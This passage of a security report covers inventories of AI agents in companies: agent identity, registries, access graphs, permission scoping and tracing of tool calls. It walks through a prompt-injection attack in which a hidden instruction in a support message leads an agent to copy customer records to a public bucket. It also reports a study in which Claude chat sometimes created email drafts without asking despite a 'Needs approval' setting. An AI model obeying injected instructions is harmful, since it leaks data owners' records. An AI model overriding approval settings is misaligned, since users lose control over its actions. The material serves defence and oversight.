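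Copies are harder because two identical agents may have different access. If the engineer gives her script to a colleague, his copy will run under his account and can read his files, so it needs its own entry. Microsoft Defender would also list a supported agent separately for each of them. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agent identity, notes that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once. It argues that nobody can enforce that an instance is unique without tying its identity to particular hardware.

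Replacing an agent can break the connection with its history. On Google Cloud, an agent's identity depends on the resource that hosts it. If a developer deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and settings, the new one gets a different identifier and none of the old permissions, which remain as inactive grants until someone removes them. An inventory that used Google's identifier as its only key would show one agent disappearing and an unrelated one arriving, so the company should assign its own number to each agent and record which agent replaced which.

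A change of tools also raises the question of whether the approval still applies. Adding a payment tool to the complaint agent should trigger a new review, but correcting a spelling mistake in its description should not. InfoQ (2026) reported that in the preview of AWS's Agent Registry, any update to a record returned it to draft status, so the team had to submit it for approval again.

Searching a registry can also miss agents. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a test in which the AWS registry's search left out draft and deprecated agents. That helps developers looking for an approved agent to reuse, but a security team running the same search could miss an agent that was still running while its updated record awaited approval. The team should list all the records instead.

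When an agent's owner leaves the company, the agent may keep running under a service account with nobody responsible for it. Elsayed and Jones found that practitioners feared agents setting themselves tasks indefinitely with no clear owner to stop them. A company can catch many agents whose owners have left by regularly comparing the owners in its inventory with its list of current employees. Naming a team as backup helps, but someone on that team still has to accept responsibility for the agent.

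### From proposed identifiers to working registries

Much of the matching would be unnecessary if every system recorded the same identifier for an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to agents' important outputs, such as purchases or requests to online services. The recipient would know that an agent was involved, and perhaps which one. The identifier could come with an agent card describing the underlying system, the particular agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it.

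A second proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would assign such an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user, because sessions with the same product can behave very differently. An ID could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates. This level of detail suits an investigation better than an inventory, because regenerating a single response would create a new instance.

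Chan, Kolt and colleagues also noted that an attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Simply including an agent's name in its requests wouldn't help, because anyone could copy the name. They suggested using digital signatures to guard against forgery and existing standards to tie an ID to a particular output.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. The public need not see the person's name. OAuth tokens provide only part of this, because each works within a particular service. They can't link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

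Some current products implement parts of these ideas. When a developer deploys an agent on a supported service, Google Cloud can assign it an identifier based on SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software. The agent also gets a 24-hour certificate that renews automatically. Google ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a stolen token wouldn't work elsewhere. If the agent acts for a user, the logs contain both identities, which is close to identity binding. But the identifier refers to a deployed agent, not a single session, and only three Google services support it, so the engineer's laptop script wouldn't get one.

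Agent cards are also in use, but for a narrower purpose. The cards that Google Cloud's registry reads through A2A list an agent's skills so that other agents can use them. The practitioners in the Credo AI study wanted cards to help a reviewer decide whether to trust an agent. A developer's description of what an agent can do is useful for that decision, but it is not evidence that the agent's access is limited.

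These registries don't yet form a common system. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure and warns that an identification system might work only for one platform's agents. Chan saw no evidence of such problems at the time. But Microsoft's registry requires separate credentials for each outside platform it imports from, which suggests that sharing records between platforms still takes considerable work.

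### Registration depends on enrolment

A registry contains only the agents that a person or program has enrolled. Google Cloud automatically registers agents deployed on its Agent Runtime. On Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software in containers, a developer must add a label that marks the software as an agent. Cloud Run, another hosting service, requires a similar setting. Without the label or setting, the agent still works normally but doesn't appear in the registry. Automatic registration covers only the project where the company has enabled the registry, so someone must register agents in other projects separately.

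Microsoft automatically enrols agents built with Copilot Studio, Foundry and Agent Builder in the Agent 365 registry, but customers have to connect or import those built elsewhere. Microsoft also warns that blueprints created earlier may be missing until someone registers them. It therefore overstates the registry's coverage when it describes it as a unified inventory of all agents operating in an organisation.

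Some people will also avoid enrolling their agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note that a user can run a downloaded model on her own hardware, where no provider can attach an identifier, and that a malicious user might do this to escape detection. Companies will therefore still need to search for agents, however good their registries become.

### What laws and guidance require

Few official documents deal specifically with listing agents, and the most relevant US ones are guidance. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft includes asset management, or keeping track of what an organisation has, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By May 2026, NIST had received more than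 1,400 comments and was still holding working sessions on the profile (NIST, 2026).

NIST (2026) also plans a volume of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, as part of a series it intends to finish in 2027. The concept paper on agent identity by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), but it proposes a project and imposes no duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise checking registries against running agents, but their advice isn't binding either.

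Binding Operational Directive 23-01, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in 2022, requires federal civilian agencies to search their networks for connected devices every seven days. It doesn't apply to private companies. The directive counts devices with network addresses, so a laptop with five agents is one asset.

The EU's AI Act doesn't contain a general duty for companies to list their agents. It requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, a rule that Chan, Kolt and colleagues cite. It also provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, but that is mainly a register of providers' systems and wouldn't list every agent on a company's laptops. EU financial firms have a broader duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires them to keep inventories of their information and technology assets. Those inventories would presumably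 include many agents, even though the law doesn't name them.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing the results of two searches. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a search of laptops finds 400 agents and a search of those laptops' network traffic finds 300. After matching, 200 agents turn out to be on both lists. The network search therefore found half of the 400 agents on the laptop list. If it also found half of all the agents, its 300 must be half the total:

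400 × 300 / 200 = 600

Together, the searches found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different agents, which leaves an estimated 100 unseen.

This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so an agent on the first list is no more likely than any other agent to be on the second. If that were true, chance alone would usually move the estimate by less than 35 in either direction. But both searches will probably find well-known commercial agents more easily than home-made scripts.

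Suppose the company really has 1,000 agents, half of them commercial and half home-made:

| Result | Commercial agents (500) | Home-made agents (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the laptop search | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Found by the network search | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Found by both | 175 | 5 | 180 |

The estimate would be 400 × 300 / 180, or about 667, which is far too low. The network search found 45% of the agents on the laptop list but only 30% of all the agents, because the laptop list consists mostly of agents that are easy to find. Agents that leave no trace in either source don't affect the calculation, so the estimate can't include them.

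Searching different places causes the opposite error. A laptop detector and a list of Copilot Studio agents would have few or no agents in common, so the formula would give far too high a total or divide by zero. Both searches need to cover the same kinds of agents over the same period.

Matching errors also change the estimate. In the first illustration, missing 50 of the 200 true matches would raise the estimate from 600 to 800. Adding 50 false matches would lower it to 480, fewer than the 500 agents the searches had actually found.

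If both searches tend to find the same easy-to-spot agents and the matching is good, the estimate is a rough minimum. The company could then thoroughly inspect a random sample of laptops, which doesn't require two independent searches. If inspectors found 40 agents on 50 laptops and the inventory listed 28 of them, the inventory would cover about 70% of the laptop agents that a careful inspection can find.

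## How to work out what an agent can reach

Effective access is usually the hardest part of an inventory entry to fill in, because someone has to combine records from several systems to work it out.

### Listed, used and effective access

Listed permissions are those an inventory or console records for an agent. Used permissions are those that appear in its logs. Effective access is everything the agent could reach if it tried.

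Accounts and programs typically use only a small part of the permissions they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used just 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code), 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents often run under the same kinds of accounts.

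An unused permission may still be necessary. An agent that restores backups might need its most powerful permission only once a year. But an attacker who takes control of the agent can use that permission too, as in the earlier example of the procurement agent.

An agent's list of permissions can leave out what the agent can reach through its user's account, or include something that a company-wide policy blocks. The names of permissions can also be uninformative. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a permission, which names an interface, from an effect, which names a consequence. One possible effect of the "send mail" permission is that a stranger receives the customer list.

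### Whose rights limit the agent

An agent using delegated access normally needs both a suitable scope and a user who has the right to the data. In an example from Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, Alice opens a OneDrive file through an application. OneDrive checks that the application has permission to read files on Alice's behalf and that Alice herself may read this file. If either check fails, the request fails. The effective permission is therefore the overlap between what the user and the application may each do, as Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains.

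An application that uses its own permissions isn't limited to what a particular user can access. In Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*, Alice writes a script that emails her team whenever a new document arrives. An administrator gives the script the Mail.Send permission, which lets it send mail as any user in the company unless the administrator also restricts it to particular mailboxes.

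Suppose a company stores 50,000 files and an employee can open 3,000 of them. An agent acting for that employee with a delegated scope for reading files can read those 3,000. If the agent has its own permission to read every file, it can read all 50,000, whoever is using it. Delegation gives little protection if the user is an administrator who can open everything.

Microsoft applies the same distinction to agent identities, so the first step is to establish which kind of access an agent has. Two complications are common. A coding agent that runs in its user's session often has no scopes, so only the user's rights and any sandbox limit it. An agent may also use the rights of someone other than the person instructing it. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes how an employee with few rights can ask a Copilot Studio agent for something and the agent can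 fetch it with the credentials of the colleague who built it.

### Access as a graph

It helps to draw all these relationships as a graph whose nodes are agents, identities, roles, credentials, tools and data. An arrow from one node to another means the first can use, become or read the second. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a similar graph, in which an arrow between two sources of information means one may access or influence the other.

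An agent's effective access is then every resource at the end of a permitted path:

E(a) = {r : a permitted path leads from agent a to resource r}

Paths matter because permissions that are each reasonable can combine to give access that none of them grants alone. Kohler describes an automated build system in a development account. It has no direct access to the company's live systems, but it can edit a small program that runs under a more powerful role. That role can switch to a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can change the live systems. Anyone who reviewed only the build system's own permissions would miss this path.

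Kohler works for SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound, a product that draws such graphs. The example holds up despite that commercial interest, but the graphs have limits. At launch, BloodHound's AWS extension covered ten AWS services, so a path through any other service could be missing. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's configuration generally can't reveal what becomes reachable downstream. A patient analyst could follow the links by hand for one agent, but this would hardly be practical for thousands.

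Agents can inherit some of their access. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists four ways an agent identity in Microsoft Entra can receive access: group memberships, Entra roles, delegated grants and application grants. An administrator can also attach permissions to the blueprint a company uses to create its agents. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* explains that new agents then inherit those permissions without anyone seeing a consent prompt. An unnecessary permission on a blueprint therefore gives excessive access to every agent that inherits it.

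Microsoft prevents agent identities from receiving many of the most powerful roles and permissions. This closes some paths but doesn't limit an agent that works in an administrator's own session.

### The search, step by step

The search works outwards from the agent:

1. Start a list with the agent and every identity it can act as. For each identity, note whether the agent has all its rights or only those in a delegated grant.
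2. Take an item from the list and look up everything it leads to directly, including groups, roles, readable credentials, tools, other agents and data.
3. Check whether any condition blocks each link. Discard blocked links, and mark a link as uncertain if the records don't settle the question.
4. Add whatever lies at the end of the remaining links to the list, together with the path and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing.
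5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every item has had its turn.
6. Pick out the data and systems on the list. These are the agent's effective access.

The search should skip an item that is already on the list with the same rights. Otherwise, two agents that can call each other would make the search loop forever. But if the search first reaches a database with read access and later finds a path with write access, it needs to follow the second path too, because write access may let the agent reach more items.

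Several conditions can block or narrow a path:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| An explicit deny | In AWS, it blocks access even if another policy allows it |
| A permissions boundary or organisation-wide policy | It usually limits access to what both it and the identity's own policies allow |
| A delegated grant | It limits access to the overlap between the scopes and the user's rights |
| An expired or revoked credential | It blocks paths through that credential, but not other paths to the same data |
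| A limit built into a tool | It may hide some data, as when a tool returns only monthly totals |
| A required approval | It blocks the path only if a person really has to approve and refuses |

These conditions can interact in confusing ways. Suppose an AWS role has a policy that lets it read storage buckets A and B, while bucket C has its own policy that lets the role read it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, the role gets every permission that either policy grants, so it can read all three. An explicit deny on B would leave A and C. A permissions boundary that mentions neither A nor C would then remove A but might leave C, because AWS lets a bucket's own policy give some types of identity access that the boundary doesn't include.

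The search should also use the limits that systems enforce, which may be looser than the approved policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research, describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service correctly accepts the credential, so the agent can send anything to anyone unless another check restores the missing limits.

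### One database listed, seven resources reached

Suppose a company's agent writes sales reports, and the agent's inventory entry lists one resource, the sales database. The agent runs under an analyst's account, and the analyst can read four databases. One of the agent's tools reads files, and a settings file on the same machine contains a token that grants write access to two storage buckets. The agent may also call the HR department's agent, which can read the payroll database.

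| Path from the reporting agent | Resources reached | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's account | Read access to the sales, customer, supplier and support databases | 4 |
| File tool, settings file, stored token | Write access to the website bucket and the archive bucket | 6 |
| HR agent | Read access to the payroll database | 7 |

The agent therefore reaches seven resources, although the inventory lists one and the logs may show that it has never used the other six.

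Each path depends on conditions that somebody has to check. If the token has expired, the total falls to five. If the HR agent checks the analyst's rights before answering, and the analyst has no right to payroll data, that path is blocked and the total is six. If both paths are blocked, the total is four. If the company also replaced the analyst's session with a delegated grant that covered only the sales database, the total would be one and the inventory entry would be correct.

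The payroll path is the hardest to judge. The reporting agent may be allowed to call the HR agent and still be unable to read the database through it, because the HR agent might answer only questions about public holidays. But if the HR agent passes payroll data to a caller with no right to see it, the reporting agent has gained a privilege through another agent, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls a confused-deputy attack. Unless someone has tested what the HR agent will return, it is safer to count payroll as reachable and mark the path as uncertain.

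A company can run the same search backwards, from the payroll database to every agent that can reach it. To do this, it needs to know who can call each agent. BeyondTrust's *Agent inventory*, the documentation for a security product, describes a panel that shows these possible callers, including other agents.

### Sensitive data and dangerous combinations

The total of seven counts every resource equally, but payroll data is much more sensitive than a list of suppliers, and write access creates different risks from read access. Each resource therefore also needs a sensitivity rating. Broad labels such as low, medium and high may be unreliable. When Noyan, an independent researcher, compared a language model's ratings of tasks on that scale with a human reviewer's, the ratings matched only 60% of the time. A specific question, such as whether the data includes bank details, would probably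 give more consistent answers.

Ratings for individual resources still miss risks that come from combining them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can exploit this combination because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions hidden in the material they read.

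The reporting agent has all three. The customer database contains private data. The support database contains messages that anybody can send to the company. The website bucket holds files that the public can download. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sends a support message with a hidden instruction to copy customer records to the website.
2. The agent reads the message while preparing a report, and the model follows the instruction.
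3. The agent reads the customer database under the analyst's account.
4. It writes the records to the website bucket with the stored token.
5. The attacker downloads them.

The attacker needs no password, and the agent stays within its effective access. The attack works only if the agent can read private data worth stealing, receives support messages through which the attacker can instruct it, and can send records out of the company through the bucket or another channel. The combination is therefore much more dangerous than the separate risks suggest, and the inventory entry, which lists only a single sales database, doesn't show this.

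Removing one part doesn't make an agent completely safe. An agent that reads untrusted messages and can delete files might do serious damage without sending anything out. Blocking every way to send data out is also difficult. Deleting the stored token would stop this attack, but Willison points out that an agent can leak data through any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or gives the user a link to click. He also distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

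Companies should check for the combination across the whole graph, because each part may come from a different path. One person may have given the analyst access to the support database, and another may have left the token in a file years earlier.

### Permission settings in five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner examined how well approval prompts and similar controls block dangerous paths in practice. They tested the Claude and ChatGPT chat applications, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode. They set up a clean environment for each, granted a few permissions where they could, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, and gave the agent tasks. They repeated the tasks under each available setting and then tried to revoke the access.

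| Agent | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude chat | With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it sometimes created a draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | They found no way in the application to revoke access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access when reopened |
| Codex | Users can have a model review actions for them, but only for all tools in a session at once |
| ChatGPT chat | It asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting |
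| ChatGPT agent mode | It accessed Gmail through its remote browser without a permission setting that could stop it |

The Claude chat result matters most for an access graph. Michael and Roesner reproduced it on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. The browser's log marked the draft as not requiring approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is fairly harmless, and the user had asked for it, but an analyst who treated "Needs approval" as a closed path would have been wrong. The ChatGPT results also show that a user who carefully controls Gmail access in chat mode may leave a second path open through the remote browser.

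Approval by a model is also becoming more common. According to Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a model decides whether to approve actions, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. That may well be better than a tired person clicking "allow", but a graph should still show such a path as open, with a filter on it.

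Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions. Eleven defined their policies formally, but none came with a proof that the software enforced those policies correctly.

The study covers products from only two companies, and Michael and Roesner could not inspect the agents' internal code. Some of the behaviour may have changed since the tests. Their results are good evidence that a settings page can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens across agents.

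### Narrowing access to the task

The usual remedy for excessive access is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). *SkillScope* (2026) applies this to individual tasks, so the same action can be appropriate for one request and excessive for another. The reporting agent needs the sales database every week, but it may need the supplier database only when someone asks about costs.

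*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) introduces a dataset of 600 tasks for testing this kind of narrowing, set in a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks from the company's policy without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the minimum permissions it needed out of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. For example, an engineer's agent needs only one permission to summarise a page of internal documentation, but its department's limit allows 12 others.

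To check the model's labels, a human reviewer labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's choices. Agreement was high: Cohen's kappa was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The reviewer then examined the 20 tasks with disagreements and judged that their own labels were wrong in 10, the model's were wrong in eight, and neither was clearly wrong in two. Kappa rose to 0.967 after these corrections. The lower figure is the better measure of independent agreement, because the reviewer settled disputes over their own labels.

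*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a design that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A fixed limit for each department must allow it, a classifier must predict from the task description that the task needs it, and no rule may forbid combining it with the other permissions. Noyan trained a small language model as the classifier on 500 of 600 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compares each method with giving every agent all 15 permissions, and counts the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the least risky.

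| Method | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limit | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Department limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| Both, plus the combination rules | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The classifier removed far more than the department limits did, which suggests that most excess access comes from treating all of a department's tasks alike. But the 84.4% includes permissions the tasks needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. On Noyan's figures, a perfect classifier would have kept every permission the tasks needed and scored at most about 85%.

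The more serious problem is the 23 tasks that would have failed or required someone to grant more access. Because there were only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission and that precision should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly restricted only 11% of tasks at its main setting but gave unnecessary permissions to 42%.

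The combination rules were meant to prevent Willison's trifecta. One rule removes web requests from an agent that can also read uploaded files. Applied after the classifier, the rules made no difference because no forbidden pair was left. Noyan also applied them directly to the department limits, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier. They reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan proposes blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission. This seems sensible, but Noyan did not test it.

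All 600 tasks are synthetic and legitimate, so the results don't show how the system performs against an attacker. Someone who can alter the task description might well get the classifier to grant more permissions. The permissions are also coarse. Permission to read a database covers both public prices and medical records, and it accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends narrowing access at other levels too, including the arguments an agent gives a tool, the data the tool returns and the rights a sub-agent receives.

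Another way to reduce access is to choose a different plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that could prepare a report on approved records locally or send a larger dataset to an outside service. If either report would be good enough, choosing the local plan reduces access more than trimming the other plan's permissions can. Agents don't reliably make such choices. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios, where six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

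### When access changes during a task

A graph drawn before a task begins shows only that moment, and an agent's needs can change as it works. Noyan describes an agent that reads a ticket about a fault, follows it to a code repository, and then has to run code to reproduce the fault. A classifier given only the original request could not have predicted this. The company can give the agent too little access and interrupt the work, or give it broad access from the start and lose much of the benefit of narrowing access.

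An agent can also acquire new access by making a call that the company has authorised. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a task in which an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The price, order and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Checking the payment would not reveal this extra access, and a refund might not remove it, because the agent could keep a working credential.

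Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource an agent acquires, finding out what the resource can actually do, and checking that against the task's limits before the agent may use it. In test cases they wrote themselves, their reference system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The method works only if every new resource passes through the quarantine, so it would miss a raw password that an agent receives in a web page.

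A graph of permissions can also miss limits that agents share. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two other agents to do it, allowing each to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two. The graph would show that both can make a purchase, but not whether one already has. A tool can also change while its name stays the same. If an update makes a tool forward its input to an outside company, the agent can send data out without receiving any new permission.

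Zhu and Wang note that in the standard general model of access rights, it is undecidable whether someone can eventually acquire a given right, which means no procedure can answer correctly for every possible system. Companies can still get useful answers for particular systems by assuming the worst. In AWS, for example, launching a computer and attaching a role to it require separate permissions. If an agent has both, the search can add everything the attachable roles can reach, even though the computer doesn't exist yet. If an agent can edit its own permissions, the search should add everything those edits could grant. The company should repeat the search whenever an agent gains a credential, a tool or another agent to call, or when one of its tools changes.

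## How an agent's actions are recorded and attributed

To find out what an agent has done, and not just what it can reach, a company has to read the records the agent left. One action can leave records in several systems with different owners.

### One tool call in five records

Suppose a developer has fixed a bug and tells the coding agent on her laptop to close ticket 4172. The agent uses a local MCP server, which sends the change to the company's online ticketing service. This could leave five records:

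| Record | What it might contain | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | Her request and the model's answers | The agent program, and perhaps the model provider |
| Tool request | The tool's name, its input and its result | The agent program, or a monitoring service that receives its telemetry |
| Operating-system process | The MCP server's process, command line and parent process | EDR software |
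| Network connection | The destination and time, and on the laptop also the process | EDR software or network equipment |
| Log of the changed system | The account that closed ticket 4172, and when | The ticketing service |

None of these records is enough alone. The tool request shows the call the model generated, but the MCP server might have failed to carry it out. The ticketing service's log shows the change but not the reason for it. EDR may record no new process when the ticket closes, because the MCP server could have been running since the developer opened the agent that morning.

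### The identifier that travels with the call

Giving the task an identifier at the start and passing it along with every call lets an investigator match the five records more reliably than by time. Matching by time might work if only one ticket closed that minute, but not if the developer had three agents closing tickets at once.

The usual format is Trace Context, a web standard. Its main field, `traceparent`, consists of a version number, a trace ID, the ID of the parent step and some flags, as the monitoring company OpenObserve explains. The trace ID stays the same throughout the task. Each step, called a span, gets its own ID and records the ID of the step that caused it. For ticket 4172, the spans might look like this:

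| Step | Trace ID | Span ID | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | T1 | A | None |
| Call to the model | T1 | B | A |
| Tool call | T1 | C | A |
| MCP server handles the call | T1 | D | C |
| Ticketing service closes the ticket | T1 | E | D |

Anyone who finds span E in the ticketing service's log can follow the parents back to the developer's request.

The MCP specification now fixes the names of the trace values attached to MCP messages, so that a trace can follow a tool call from the agent program through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some developers were already attaching these values, but without fixed names, a trace would break if one developer wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix to it. The new version also drops the session ID that remote servers used to issue, so investigators can no longer use it to group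 a client's calls. It deprecates MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, for structured records.

Adoption is incomplete. When the specification took effect on 28 July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was still rolling out across Claude products. Version 2 of the official Python package for MCP passes on the trace automatically, but servers on version 1 need patches to the package's internal code, according to the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar feature for programs built on Copilot, but calls it advanced and says most users don't need it.

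The names of the other fields aren't settled either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for agent and conversation IDs, and an operation called `execute_tool`. These conventions are still in "Development" status and had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Two products may therefore record the same action under different names.

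Even with perfect tracing, the trace ID would probably not appear in all five records. EDR software identifies a process by its number, start time and device, and normally doesn't record trace IDs. To connect the two, the agent's record would need to include both the process number and the start time, because operating systems reuse process numbers. Network equipment can't read a trace ID inside encrypted traffic. The ticketing service may discard the ID, leaving the investigator to match records by ticket number, account and time. OpenObserve adds that traces often break at background jobs, queues and older systems, so the trace could easily be lost when an agent leaves work for a nightly job.

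### What an agent records by default

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, but someone has to turn this on. According to *Claude Code*, Last9's documentation for its monitoring service, the events for one request share a prompt ID, so an analyst can put them in order. Anthropic explains that tracing, which is still in beta, shows the work of any sub-agents under the agent that started them.

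Much of the content is exported only if the company turns it on. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists separate settings, all off by default, for the text of prompts, the model's responses and the details of tool calls, which include shell commands and the names of MCP tools. A company that turned on only telemetry might learn that Claude Code had run a shell command successfully in two seconds, but not which command, though its EDR software may well have recorded the command line.

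Administrators can lock the address that receives the telemetry so that developers can't redirect it, but a developer can still turn off an export unless the administrator locks that setting too. Claude Code also doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so if it runs a script that calls another service, the script's own activity may be missing from the export. A gap in the agent's records is therefore poor evidence that the agent was idle.

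### Person or agent?

The ticketing service's log records the account whose credential came with the request. If the agent uses the developer's credential, the entry is the same whether the agent or the developer closed the ticket. This problem is likely to be common, since Columbus reports that at the September conference CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described agents as "using the user's identity".

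If one account closes 60 tickets in a minute, software is probably responsible, although it could be an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. The service may also record the name of the program that sent the request, but most programs can supply any name.

The laptop's process records are usually better evidence. When the developer types `git push` in a terminal, the command's parent is the terminal's shell. When the agent runs the same command, the agent program is among its ancestors. These records are less reliable when the agent controls her browser, because clicks by either of them come from the same browser process. If the agent suggests a command and she pastes it into the terminal without reading it, the records would correctly attribute the command to her but leave out the agent's part.

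Recording both names would be simpler. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, recommends sending two identifiers with each call, one for the user who delegated the authority and one for the agent that carried out the operation. The ticketing service could then log that the developer's agent had closed the ticket on her behalf. The identifiers are sent in an unsigned plain-text field, so they are reliable only if no program that handles them falsifies them.

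A record that correctly names both the user and the agent still doesn't show what the user wanted. The agent might have closed a ticket because the user asked it to, or because it followed a hidden instruction in another ticket. Investigators need the prompt and whatever else the model had read to tell which happened.

Columbus goes further, writing that an agent completely breaks the audit chain. He uses the claim to introduce a comment from Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who now runs security at the testing firm Cobalt and doesn't work for any of the vendors in the article. The claim seems true when an agent uses a person's credential and leaves no other record. But much of the chain remains intact if the company has joined the agent's records to the service's log.

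### Records from the agent platform and from the device

Security companies disagree publicly about which records matter most. SentinelOne's chief product officer, Chris Corde, told the trade publication CRN that conventional EDR can't see activity inside agent platforms (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). A week earlier, SentinelOne had introduced a product that connects a prompt with the actions that follow. It uses technology from Prompt Security, which SentinelOne bought for $180 million, according to CRN's *5 Big SentinelOne AI Announcements At OneCon 2025* (2025).

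CrowdStrike, which sells software that runs on endpoints, argues that the endpoint is the only enforcement point with complete visibility of what agents execute. In the same launch, it warned that agents produce "orders of magnitude more telemetry" than people or traditional applications, and offered its own log system as a cheaper place to store it.

Both companies have an obvious interest in these claims, and both are partly right:

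| Question | Agent platform's records | EDR records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | Yes, if the company logs content | Usually not |
| Which tool did the model request? | Yes, if the company logs tool details | Only if the request started a recognisable process |
| What did a shell command do on the laptop? | The command and its output | The processes, file activity and connections that followed |
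| What did a local MCP server do? | Only what it returned to the agent | Its processes, file activity and connections |
| What did a remote tool do? | Only what it returned to the agent | Little more than a connection |

SentinelOne's and CrowdStrike's products are more alike than you would expect from the companies' arguments. SentinelOne combines prompt records with its existing endpoint software. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian combines endpoint telemetry with prompts and tool calls, which suggests that endpoint telemetry alone is incomplete. Guardian does this only for supported agents, so for a home-made script it may record only endpoint telemetry.

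Corde's criticism of products that monitor agents from the network is less convincing. He is right that they can't observe an agent changing local files. But Claude's models run on remote servers, although he said that Claude on a laptop effectively has the model embedded in it. Prompts therefore cross the network, where a gateway that decrypts the traffic could read them.

### A theft that the prompts don't show

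CrowdStrike demonstrated the limits of prompt records at its September conference. In the demonstration, which Columbus describes, Claude Code installed a plug-in from a public code repository. The plug-in set up a local MCP server that stole credentials each time the agent called a tool, although nobody had manipulated the model.

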